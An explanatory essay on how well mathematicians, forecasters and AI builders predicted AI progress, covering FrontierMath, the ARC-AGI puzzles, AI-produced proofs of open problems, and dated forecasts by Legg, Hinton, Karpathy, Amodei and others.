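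Epoch AI had interviewed three winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, and Evan Chen, an expert on mathematical competitions. Terence Tao, who had contributed some of the problems, thought they would resist AI for at least several years. According to Ars Technica's *New secret math benchmark stumps AI models and PhDs alike* (2024), he suggested that the only way to solve them in the near term was to combine a semi-expert, a modern AI and algebra software. In the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* (2024), a forum for people who write computer-checked proofs, one participant found even a score of 2 percent very impressive and compared an AI with a very high score to one that could beat the top humans at Go.

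Epoch also asked when AI would do mathematical research. Richard Borcherds thought it wouldn't happen in the next year and almost certainly would within a hundred years, and settled on "about ten years or so". Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three or four years, though he agreed it might be possible within a decade if somebody paid for an effort like the Manhattan Project. Borcherds gave little weight to mathematicians who say AI will never do something because it doesn't understand. Decades earlier, strong chess players had told him that computers would soon stop improving, but the computers kept getting better.

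About six weeks after the launch, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 percent of the FrontierMath problems. People disputed this figure because OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and could see most of it, and because Epoch AI hadn't run the test. For a smaller model, o3-mini, OpenAI reported 32 percent and Epoch measured 11. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* gives three possible reasons for such gaps. OpenAI may have used better software around the model, allowed it more computation per question, or tested it on a different set of problems (180, compared with Epoch's 290).

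If OpenAI had trained its models on the problems it could see, they should do better on those than on the ones Epoch AI withholds. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for a later model. On the main part of the benchmark, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 42 percent of the others. On the hardest part, it solved 25 percent of those OpenAI could see and 55 percent of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test is too small to rule out a modest advantage, but there is no sign in these results that access explains the scores.

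Although the result was disputed, it led Epoch to want harder problems. According to the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences' *Can ChatGPT win a Fields Medal?*, thirty academics met at Epoch's office in Berkeley in 2025 to write a new level, Tier 4, with problems that would take top researchers weeks or months to solve together. The table shows the best scores on Tier 4 over time. The July figure comes from Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*, a prediction market that recorded the score on launch day. The next three come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*. The May figure comes from AgentWiki, and the last from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026).

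| When | System | Tier 4 score | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6% | Original set |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Original set |
| End of 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Original set |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 31% | Original set |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Original set |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) | 48% | Original set |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | Corrected set |

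The last step looks more sudden than it was, because Epoch had changed the test. In a notice of 11 May 2026 in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, Epoch AI warned that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the final figure as 42 percent. Of the 50 problems in Tier 4, Epoch corrected 12 and removed 7. If every faulty problem had made a correct answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62 percent on the original set (31 of 50), and a system that scored 48 percent would already have been most of the way to that limit. That assumption is extreme, since a model could still give the expected answer to some of the faulty problems, but the errors must have made the models look further from full marks than they were.

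The software around the model mattered too. The AI co-mathematician, a system of cooperating agents, scored 48 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro on its own scored 19 percent.

By September, AI had solved every Tier 4 problem at least once and Epoch had declared the tier saturated. That was about 22 months after Tao forecast "several years at least" for much easier problems, so his estimate was too long. His other remark, about needing a semi-expert in the near term, held for a few weeks or for several months, depending on whether you accept OpenAI's o3 score.

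By October 2025, existing models had together solved 57 percent of FrontierMath problems on at least one attempt. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* estimates that repeating the runs forever would leave the total below 70 percent. The estimate was careful but easy to misread. It covered only existing models, so it could not show how long the benchmark would last, just as a list of mistakes by a small version of GPT-3 could not show what the large one would be able to do. Some of the apparent ceiling may also have come from the faulty problems, which nobody had yet counted.

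Forecasts made a few months ahead were more accurate. At one point, traders on Manifold gave a 50 percent chance that the best Tier 4 score at the end of 2025 would be between 10 and 20 percent, and a 28 percent chance that it would be between 20 and 30 percent. Gemini 3 Pro scored 19 percent, within the range they considered most likely.

### The ARC puzzles

The best-known language models had improved only from 0 percent (GPT-3, 2020) to about 5 percent (GPT-4o, 2024) on Chollet's ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7 percent within the test's spending limit and 87.5 percent with about 170 times as much computation. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough. His view that larger language models alone wouldn't solve the puzzles had proved right for five years, and o3 did work differently, using a lot of computation on each puzzle. But this view wasn't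 enough to predict when such a system would arrive.

He then forecast that a second version of the test, which was in preparation, might cut o3's score to under 30 percent, even with heavy computation, while a smart person would still score over 95 percent. When ARC Prize, the non-profit he co-founded, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, o3 scored under 5 percent. He was right about o3, but his forecast didn't cover later models, and GPT-5.2 passed 50 percent that December.

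ARC-AGI-3, which followed in March 2026, puts a system into small interactive games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules by playing. People can solve all of them. ARC Prize reported that the best score among leading models was 0.5 percent at launch and 30 percent in July, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra got two scores on ARC-AGI-3 that differ only because of the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 62.7 percent, at a cost of $26,000, in ARC Prize's Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9 percent, for $19,000, in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long conversations (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize uses the Standard score to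 compare models, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announces that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". A forecaster who was asked in March whether AI would pass 90 percent by October would have needed to predict the harness as well as the model.

ARC Prize designed each version of its benchmark to be harder for AI than the one before, but models caught up faster each time. A leading model first scored above 50 percent on ARC-AGI-1 after about five years, on ARC-AGI-2 after nine months, and on ARC-AGI-3 in under six months. Extending this trend would have given a better forecast than judging from the 0.5 percent score how much the models still lacked.

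### From saturated benchmarks to open problems

People who expected slower progress can reply that they were forecasting a breakthrough, not a benchmark score, and that the breakthrough hasn't happened even though models did well on the benchmark early. FrontierMath requires a final answer, and Epoch said in 2024 that solving its problems wasn't quite the same as constructing original proofs. ARC Prize likewise doesn't claim that Astra has reached human-level general intelligence, although it aces ARC-AGI-3 in one harness.

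The best evidence for this reply comes from a test that Epoch helped to build. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 problems that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems, had picked them from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra, which had just saturated Tier 4, solved two problems (3 percent), and the other four systems solved none.

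The reply is right that a saturated benchmark can leave most research problems unsolved. But that doesn't justify the forecasts, because models had begun to solve some open problems too. For comparison, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve worked with a team of mathematicians on 67 problems in 2025, slightly improving on the best known solution to 23 and matching it on another 36. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how often the same distance can occur among points in a plane. In July a mathematician said that Claude had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. On 1 August OpenAI published results on ten more open problems.

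Tao complained in a lecture that summer that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody can work out a success rate. He also pointed out that outsiders often can't tell how much a human guided the model or how much of the solution was already in print. For example, in October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. Bloom replied that "open" on his site only meant he didn't know of a solution, and that GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed (The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*).

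The claims became much larger in the autumn of 2026. In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem (Mint, *OpenAI says it has solved a millennium prize problem*). The problem concerns the equations for fluid flow and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth a million dollars. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from the same unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*).

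According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 open problems and claimed results on 372 of them, about 9 percent. It claimed full solutions for 63 percent of the 372 and special cases for another 27 percent. If every claim is correct, the model fully solved roughly 6 percent of the problems it tried. This partly answers Tao's complaint, because the release includes the number of problems tried. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results and hasn't published the problems the model failed to solve.

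Mathematicians disagreed sharply about the manuscripts. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University, quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*, wrote that a person who proved the result related to the Riemann hypothesis would get "an instant Fields Medal". The Harvard mathematician Michael Douglas spoke of a new era. In Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University calls some of the texts AI garbage and says he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them to him. An association of mathematicians asked its colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. Some of this anger was about how the company behaves, so it is weak evidence about whether the proofs are right.

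Checks have so far found errors, but not enough to discredit the release. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error and reworked 14 others, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. About 42 percent of the main results come with a complete Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors that may be serious.

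A Lean proof settles a problem only if the code states that problem correctly, and Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes didn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, but one different from the paper's (Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*).

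In late October OpenAI claimed three more results. One is a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the equations behind much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. On 10 November a committee of five outside physicists said it was satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code stated the right problem, but they didn't claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. Another is a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed claim about how fast any algorithm can solve certain problems. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI rivendica tre scoperte scientifiche, c'è anche Kakeya* reports that two of the people who proposed the hypothesis, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, agreed to review the disproof with Ryan Williams of MIT.

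If most of this holds up, Tao's doubt about unassisted research within three or four years looks too cautious after two, at least for proving theorems. Research also includes choosing the questions. Some mathematicians suspect that the model chose some of its own, because they were too specialised for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of, but OpenAI hadn't replied to *Scientific American* about this. In an August 2026 talk, Tao treated problem solving as only one part of mathematics and asked what people do mathematics for (Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026)). That is a fair point whether or not the speaker has made a forecast, but it would be easy to keep redefining "research" as whatever AI hasn't done yet.

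Specialists kept underestimating how close AI was to solving hard problems, even when the models were clearly improving. In August 2026 the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz suggested to a colleague that AI might one day settle the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had worked on for more than a decade, and he thought she was joking. Two months later, a solution appeared among OpenAI's manuscripts. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* quotes her husband, Scott Aaronson, as saying that things happen faster than you expect "even when you update on the last thing happening faster than you expected".

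This could be the treadmill Yudkowsky described, but the date of these results also depended on decisions that outsiders couldn't see. OpenAI said it ran its best model on the Millennium problems, and spent millions of dollars on computing, only after hearing that Anthropic had already solved at least one. A mathematician who judged the model's ability correctly in August could still have failed to predict the September results.

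Other specialists gave testable reasons for their forecasts. In January 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt argued in an Epoch AI podcast, *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, that AI might stay very uneven. The score of 3 percent on *FrontierMath Erdős* in the year that Tier 4 fell is quite good evidence for him. Edward Witten, who helped to write the official statement of the Yang–Mills problem, guessed in November that a solution to its unsolved half is "pretty far off", though he admitted that he might sound foolish. He explains in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* that Tadeusz Balaban had worked out a route in the 1980s to the half OpenAI claims to have solved, and that he knows of no similar route to the other half. His guess therefore rests on more than a sense of difficulty, but it still assumes that the model needs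 a human route.

### What the builders expected

Of the builders' mistaken forecasts, Brown's is the easiest to check because he has described it himself. In late 2021, before he joined OpenAI, he told Ilya Sutskever over a meal that human-level AI was quite far away. Language models needed a general way to reason, and he was "convinced incorrectly" that this would take a long time to find. According to a summary of another interview on TubeGraph, a site with machine-made summaries of videos, he expected it to take at least a decade, and it took two or three years. The longer transcript at Latent Space gives no number, so the decade figure comes only from the summary, though the two accounts otherwise agree.

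He was right about what was missing, but he assumed that a big unanswered question would take a long time to answer, which is close to what Yudkowsky says researchers do. Sutskever agreed that models needed something more, but thought it might not be that hard. Brown learned later that Sutskever and others at OpenAI had already been working on reinforcement learning for language models, with some success. The person with the unpublished results made the better forecast, as Hassabis did before the Lee Sedol match.

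A survey of OpenAI's staff in early 2024 would have found a wide range of views on reasoning models, even though they all had access to the same secret results. Brown thought the evidence became conclusive in October or November 2023, almost a year before the release of o1, after a gradual series of encouraging signs. Colleagues still argued about whether the work was important and how much computing power to take from other projects. Many researchers had wanted reinforcement learning for a different reason, to get more out of limited training data. One person left for a competing laboratory believing that OpenAI was overrating the new models, and changed their mind only when their new colleagues reacted to o1 with alarm and rearranged their research around it.

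Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, says that if someone had described the next five years to him in 2021, he would have called it crazy. That year, he and his colleagues jumped up and down when a model scored 55 percent on a set of primary-school word problems, slightly below a group of children aged nine to twelve. He thinks people are very bad at internalizing exponential growth, "even people inside OpenAI". Chen is speaking from memory, and companies benefit from the story that progress outran everyone's expectations, but his account agrees with what Brown says about the same year.

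The International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students, is a cleaner test because people had estimated the probability that an AI would win a gold medal. In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, publicly debated how suddenly AI would advance. Christiano, who expected fairly smooth progress, gave an 8 percent chance of an AI winning gold by 2025. Yudkowsky gave at least 16 percent. Forecasters in a tournament the next year also thought it unlikely.

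In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, three people at OpenAI achieved its result in a two-month sprint. They used general reinforcement learning methods for tasks that are hard to check automatically, rather than a system built for formal proofs. The model solved five of the six problems and reported that it couldn't solve the last. Brown wrote at the time that the result had surprised many researchers at OpenAI. If he was right, those researchers were in the position of Yudkowsky's outside physicist, at least for the two months of the sprint.

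Yudkowsky's forecast was slightly better than Christiano's. He gave the gold medal a 16% chance and Christiano gave it 8%, so someone who had trusted them equally should afterwards have favored Yudkowsky by 2 to 1. Both thought that it probably wouldn't happen, and one result can't show whether either man was well calibrated.

Some insiders did expect reasoning models to work, or say they did. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's head of research, calls reasoning the third fundamental component, after the standard network design and large-scale training on text, and argues that no others are missing (Sequoia Capital's *The Breakthroughs Needed for AGI Have Already Been Made*). He said this after o1 had appeared, so it is a forecast about what comes next and doesn't show that he foresaw the success of reasoning models.

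Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that AI had advanced roughly as he expected, from the level of a smart school student to that of a doctoral student, give or take a year or two, though he wouldn't have predicted how far ahead coding would be. To support his claim that reinforcement learning scales as training on text did, he pointed to other companies' published results, in which scores on contests such as the AIME, a hard American school competition, rise in a straight line against the logarithm of training time:

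score ≈ a + b · log₁₀(T)

where *T* is how long the model trains and *b* is the number of points each tenfold increase adds. Amodei says that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. If so, builders can now forecast reasoning scores by trend, as Kaplan's group forecast the loss. The line has to bend near 100 percent, though. Amodei is less sure about work that is hard to verify, and gave making a fundamental scientific discovery as an example. The mathematics of 2026 doesn't settle that doubt, because a computer can check a proof.

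Brown was more careful about dates by then. When OpenAI published its ten solved problems in August 2026, one of his colleagues wrote that his jaw had dropped ten times, which suggests that even insiders hadn't expected so many. Brown added that there were "no Millennium Prize problems (yet)", and that OpenAI hadn't spent much on each problem and could let the models think for much longer (Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). The company announced its Navier–Stokes solution less than six weeks later.

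## Dated forecasts by people who build AI systems

Brown and Chen described their mistaken forecasts from memory, years later. A forecast published at the time is better evidence, because anyone can check its wording and date. People who build AI systems have published many, but two things make it hard to learn from them.

People remember the forecasters who were right and ask them how they knew, even when they were right by chance. Suppose a hundred researchers each name a year for the same milestone, with their answers spread evenly over the next twenty years. If the milestone is reached in that period, about five will have named the right year and about fifteen will have been right to within a year, even if none of them knew anything about when it would happen.

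Builders also gain from predicting fast progress. A company that expects to automate most office work in three years will find it easier to raise money and hire people than one that expects to need thirty. Mowshowitz thought incentives pushed researchers the other way, toward calling advances "far off". Both can be true, since professors and chief executives answer to different audiences, and a forecast from either is better evidence of what they believe when it goes against their interests.

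A forecast should therefore count as foresight only if it meets four conditions:

- A dated copy exists from before the event. Nobody can credit Amodei with his memo on scaling until one appears.
- It names a date, or a probability together with a date.
- It is specific enough that a stranger could tell whether it came true.
- The person's other forecasts are on view too. Levy's correct date for chess looks less impressive beside his date for Go.

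A forecast that comes true may have been right for the wrong reason, as Hsu's was. The table lists the main cases by date.

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | By December 2009 | Human-level AI | 2025 to 2028 | Open |
| Shane Legg | December 2011 | An impressive "proto-AGI" | End of 2019 | Too early |
| Andrej Karpathy | October 2012 | Understanding a comic photograph is "really, really far away" | No date | First attempts in 2022 |
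| Geoffrey Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning outperforms radiologists | 2021, or perhaps 2026 | Too early, at least for the job |
| Mark Zuckerberg | January 2025 | AI that works like a mid-level engineer | End of 2025 | He later said agents were slower than he expected |
| Dario Amodei | March 2025 | AI writes 90 percent of code | September 2025 | Over 80 percent at his own company in May 2026 |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | A detailed scenario of AI progress | 2025 to 2027 | 65 to 75 percent of the forecast pace |
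| Andrej Karpathy | October 2025 | Human-level AI | About 2035 | Open |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI declared it met |

### Karpathy's photograph

On 22 October 2012 Andrej Karpathy, who later helped to found OpenAI and ran AI at Tesla, published a gloomy blog post, *The state of Computer Vision and AI* (Karpathy, 2012), which listed what a person has to work out to find a particular photograph funny. In the photograph, Barack Obama's trip director is weighing himself, unaware that Obama is behind him with a toe on the scale. The viewer has to realize that some of the people are reflections in mirrors, and to recognize the scale partly from the man's posture, because it is only a few white pixels. The viewer also has to know that pressing on a scale raises the reading, that the man can't see behind himself, and that people worry about their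 weight, so he is about to get an unpleasant surprise. The onlookers are laughing because they know this, and it is a little funnier because the president is responsible.

The first item on Karpathy's list of what a viewer needs to know to get the joke was that the people are in a hallway. *Revisiting Karpathy's "State of Computer Vision and AI"* (Eversberg, 2024) reproduces a caption that places them in a volleyball locker room at the University of Texas. Karpathy still got the joke, so a viewer doesn't need every item on the list.

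In 2012, the best vision systems labeled whole images or drew boxes around objects. Karpathy couldn't see how anyone would write an algorithm that reasoned about a scene, or even collect data that would teach a computer how a scale works. He had heard the argument that more images, video and "maybe text", plus a few training tricks, would be enough, but he doubted it. He thought many crucial pieces were missing and that computers might need bodies and years of experience in the world.

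Nearly ten years later, DeepMind built a system much like the one he doubted. Flamingo (Alayrac, Donahue and colleagues, 2022) combined a network trained to match images with captions and a language model with 70 billion parameters. DeepMind trained it to predict the text that accompanies pictures, using about 43 million web pages, two billion captioned images and 27 million short videos. None of this data had been labelled for machine learning, and the system had no body. With 32 examples of a task in its prompt, Flamingo beat systems specially trained on around a thousand times more examples on 6 of 16 tests.

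In May 2022 a DeepMind researcher, Roman Ring, tried Flamingo on the Obama photograph. The Decoder reported that Karpathy called the result "not exactly convincing, but cute". Some of Flamingo's answers were wrong, and the questions had led it toward the right ones. Karpathy couldn't tell whether it had got the joke, but he thought it was "clearly on track to" do so.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains better explanations of other jokes. In one example, GPT-4 explained why it is funny to pair a caption about the beauty of the earth from space with a picture of chicken nuggets arranged like a map of the world. OpenAI chose these examples, but about six months later it let paying customers try GPT-4 on their own pictures. The Decoder's *11 creative ways to use GPT-4's vision features in ChatGPT* describes customers using GPT-4 to explain cartoons and memes.

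The Obama photograph is no longer a good test. Karpathy's explanation of the joke has been on the web since 2012, so a model trained on web text may have read the answer. Azerbayev's *Flamingo* (2023), a lecture for a course at Yale, presented the post as "Andrej Karpathy's CV Challenge". Some items on Karpathy's list are harder for current models than others. *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?* tested several general models from 2024 and 2025 on standard vision tasks, such as outlining objects and judging depth. The models did better at recognizing what was in a picture than at its geometry, and specialist systems beat them. Most of the general models can only answer in text, which is a disadvantage when the task is to draw an outline. Still, a model may be able to explain the joke without being able to say exactly where Obama's foot is.

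Karpathy named no year, and "really, really far away" could mean ten years or fifty, so his post does not meet the condition about dates. His reasons are easier to check. He was right that getting suitable training data would be a central problem, but wrong that web data and ordinary learning methods would leave a computer so far from explaining a joke like this one.

His list may have misled him, because it made one problem look like ten. Suppose each of ten missing pieces takes ten years to find on average, and researchers find them independently. The average wait for the last piece is

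10 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10) ≈ 29 years.

If a single method provides all ten pieces, the average wait is ten years. Learning to predict text taught models a good deal about physics, psychology and presidents at once. Forecasters need to know which pieces are missing, as Yudkowsky argued, but also which ones will arrive together.

Karpathy later gave a forecast with a rough date. In an interview with Patel, quoted in *Karpathy on Dwarkesh Podcast* (2025), he described the remaining problems as tractable but difficult and said, "If I just average it out, it just feels like a decade to me." He also mentioned having watched other people's predictions succeed or fail for about fifteen years. The first reason is almost entirely about how hard the problems feel, while the second is the kind of evidence that could correct that feeling. Nobody can score the forecast until about 2035, unless human-level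 AI arrives first.

### Hinton's two mistakes

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has both overestimated and underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2016 he told an audience in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was obvious that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

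Following Hinton's advice was a mistake, because a doctor who started training as a radiologist in 2016 would have finished in the early 2020s, when radiologists were in demand. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55 percent more radiologists in 2025 than in 2016, according to *The New York Times*. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

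Hinton's forecast fails the specificity condition because "do better than radiologists" can mean reading a certain type of scan more accurately or doing the whole job. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and decide which scans to order. Someone who scores only scan reading might find that he was a few years early, or hardly early for some types of scan.

In the spring of 2023 Hinton left Google and said he had changed his mind about when machines would become smarter than people. He told *The New York Times* that he used to think this was 30 to 50 years away, or even longer. His new estimate was 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence". Among other things, he was impressed that Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, much as Karpathy had wanted a computer to do.

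Hinton's earlier estimate comes from his own memory, and it varied. Two months before, he had told CBS that he used to expect 20 to 50 years. Like Wright's "fifty years", the estimate has no dated copy to check it against. People often cite this change of mind as an example of an expert who predicted too late a date, but the earlier estimate may also turn out to have been right, since human-level AI could still take decades.

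Hinton's new estimate is 2028 to 2043, and he was open about his doubts. The range is wide enough to fit many outcomes, which is reasonable if he is that uncertain, but a correct forecast will be weaker evidence of good judgement than if he had correctly named 2030.

### Legg's 2028

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, is the best candidate for a builder who was right all along. Accounts differ about when he first published his forecast for human-level AI. Lifeboat Foundation's *Google AI Chief Says There's a 50% Chance We'll Hit AGI* traces it to a blog post from the end of 2011, while *Shane Legg*, on Frontier Voices, an unofficial site that tracks AI leaders' statements, gives 2009. The earlier year is right, at least for a forecast of this kind. *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, a blog post from December 2009, reports that Legg expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028,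 with a 90 percent chance that it would come between 2018 and 2036. In his 2011 post, he wrote that he was "once again" leaving his prediction unchanged.

Shane Legg put the most likely date for human-level AI around 2025, with 2018 as the early end of his 90 percent range. If he divided the remaining 10 percent equally between earlier and later dates, he gave it only a 5 percent chance of arriving before 2018. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, part of an online tally of AI predictions, mistakenly marks the forecast as failed because human-level AI didn't arrive around 2018.

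By 2011 he had described his estimate as a log-normal distribution, a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. Its peak was at 2025 and its average at 2028. If the curve starts when he wrote, the peak is 13 years away and the average is 16. Those two numbers determine the whole curve and put its halfway point at about the end of 2026, so the usual summary, "50 percent by 2028", slightly understates the probability his curve implies.

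Legg has repeated that summary ever since, including to Patel in 2023 and to the mathematician Hannah Fry in December 2025. But a forecaster who says the same thing for long enough has changed his forecast. The 2011 curve gave a 43.1 percent chance of arrival by the end of 2025 and 63.6 percent by the end of 2028. Once 2025 had ended without human-level AI, the curve implied

P(by end of 2028 | not by end of 2025) = (0.636 − 0.431) / (1 − 0.431) ≈ 0.36

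Legg's 50 percent forecast in December 2025 was more optimistic than his original one. Recent progress may have impressed him, which would be a good reason to raise the figure.

He may also be forecasting something easier now than he was in 2009. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* gives his current definition of minimal AGI, an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expects full AGI, which would cover exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years later. If his 2009 forecast of human-level AI meant minimal AGI, his date hasn't moved, but if it meant full AGI, his date has slipped from about 2028 to between 2031 and 2034.

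The rest of his record is mixed. In 2009 he also expected computers that perform 10¹⁸ operations a second to be commonplace by 2020. The first to reach that speed on the standard test, Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, did so in 2022, and such machines are still rare. In 2011 he predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve simple, unfamiliar problems. No single system could do all that at the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, one network that could chat, caption pictures, play video games and control a robot arm, appeared in May 2022 but couldn't process sound.

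Both of these shorter forecasts were too early by two years or more. They were also the ones that could have tested Legg's model of progress before 2028. Still, an error of a few years over a decade is small, much smaller than in most forecasts of computer Go. Legg expected learned, general systems when few researchers did.

Legg's forecast comes closer to meeting the four conditions than anything else in the table, because it has a dated source, a probability and a record that others can check. It is only one forecast, though. If human-level AI arrives in 2028, Legg will deserve credit, but so will people who guessed a date in the 2020s for worse reasons. His position at DeepMind is partly why people remember what he wrote in 2009.

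### Amodei on code

In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, and possibly nearly all of it within twelve. The forecast was unusually clear for the head of an AI company, although he didn't specify whose code he meant.

The figure most favorable to his forecast comes from his own company. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. May 2026 was 14 months after his forecast of 90 percent within six months. Most companies don't build their own AI coding system, so their shares are probably lower.

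Amodei has since said that the forecast came true in some places, including Anthropic. Different ways of counting could explain the conflict. A company can count lines of code or whole changes, and can include or leave out lines that a program suggested and a person then edited. The forecast didn't specify how to count, and Anthropic, which made the forecast, also does the counting and sells the product.

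The share of lines written by AI still rose from a few percent to over 80 percent in little more than a year, so a forecast of "20 percent by 2026" would have misled Anthropic's managers much more than his did. But he also said that many people had misunderstood his forecast, because writing 90 percent of the lines is very different from doing 90 percent of a software engineer's work. Hinton had the same trouble with his forecast about radiologists. Both men saw how well a system did part of a job, and many listeners thought they were predicting it would do the whole job.

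### Zuckerberg and *AI 2027*

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in January 2025 that Meta and its competitors would probably have an AI that year that could work as a mid-level engineer. In July 2026 he said that agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had advanced more slowly than he expected. He didn't say when he had expected that progress, so nobody can calculate how wrong he was. He probably meant it, because Meta was spending heavily on agents and he had a reason to praise them. But Meta had fallen behind other laboratories, and it is more comfortable for the head of a company that is behind to think the whole field is slow.

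Commercial motives can't explain every forecast that was too early. *AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, described month by month how AI might speed up AI research and pass human ability within a few years. Its lead author, Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI and had no model to sell. The project later compared its forecasts with what had happened and concluded that progress was running at roughly 65 to 75 percent of the scenario's pace.

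At that pace, an event that the scenario places in April 2027, two years after publication, would happen between December 2027 and May 2028, or 32 to 37 months after publication (24 ÷ 0.75 and 24 ÷ 0.65). The delay could grow, because in the scenario each generation of AI helps to build the next, so a late start would also postpone the acceleration that follows.

The project made its work much easier to check than the others did. It published many specific, dated predictions, then graded them itself, and the grade was unflattering. Forecasters who grade themselves have some freedom in choosing what to count, especially when they combine many different predictions into one percentage. But the scenario is public, so anyone who distrusts the grade can redo it.

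*AI 2027* is weaker evidence about frontier researchers, because Kokotajlo had worked on forecasting and policy at OpenAI rather than on building its models. He is closer to an outsider who knows the insiders. People took the scenario seriously partly because his 2021 scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, had anticipated quite a lot of what happened to chatbots. But many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021, and readers mostly went back to the one whose account had held up. *AI 2027* is useful partly because it was well known before anyone could tell whether it was right.

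### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025 OpenAI announced goals of having an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, added that the company might totally fail at them.

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached the first goal, an AI research intern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines the intern as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the work and set the research priorities. OpenAI based its claim on its own measurements. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a human to step in.

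Whether that meets the goal depends on what counts as an intern. Human interns often need help, so needing help doesn't rule a system out. But if a system usually needs help with tasks that take less than a working day, it is hard to be confident that it can handle tasks that take several days. The figure also leaves out tasks that the system failed even with help.

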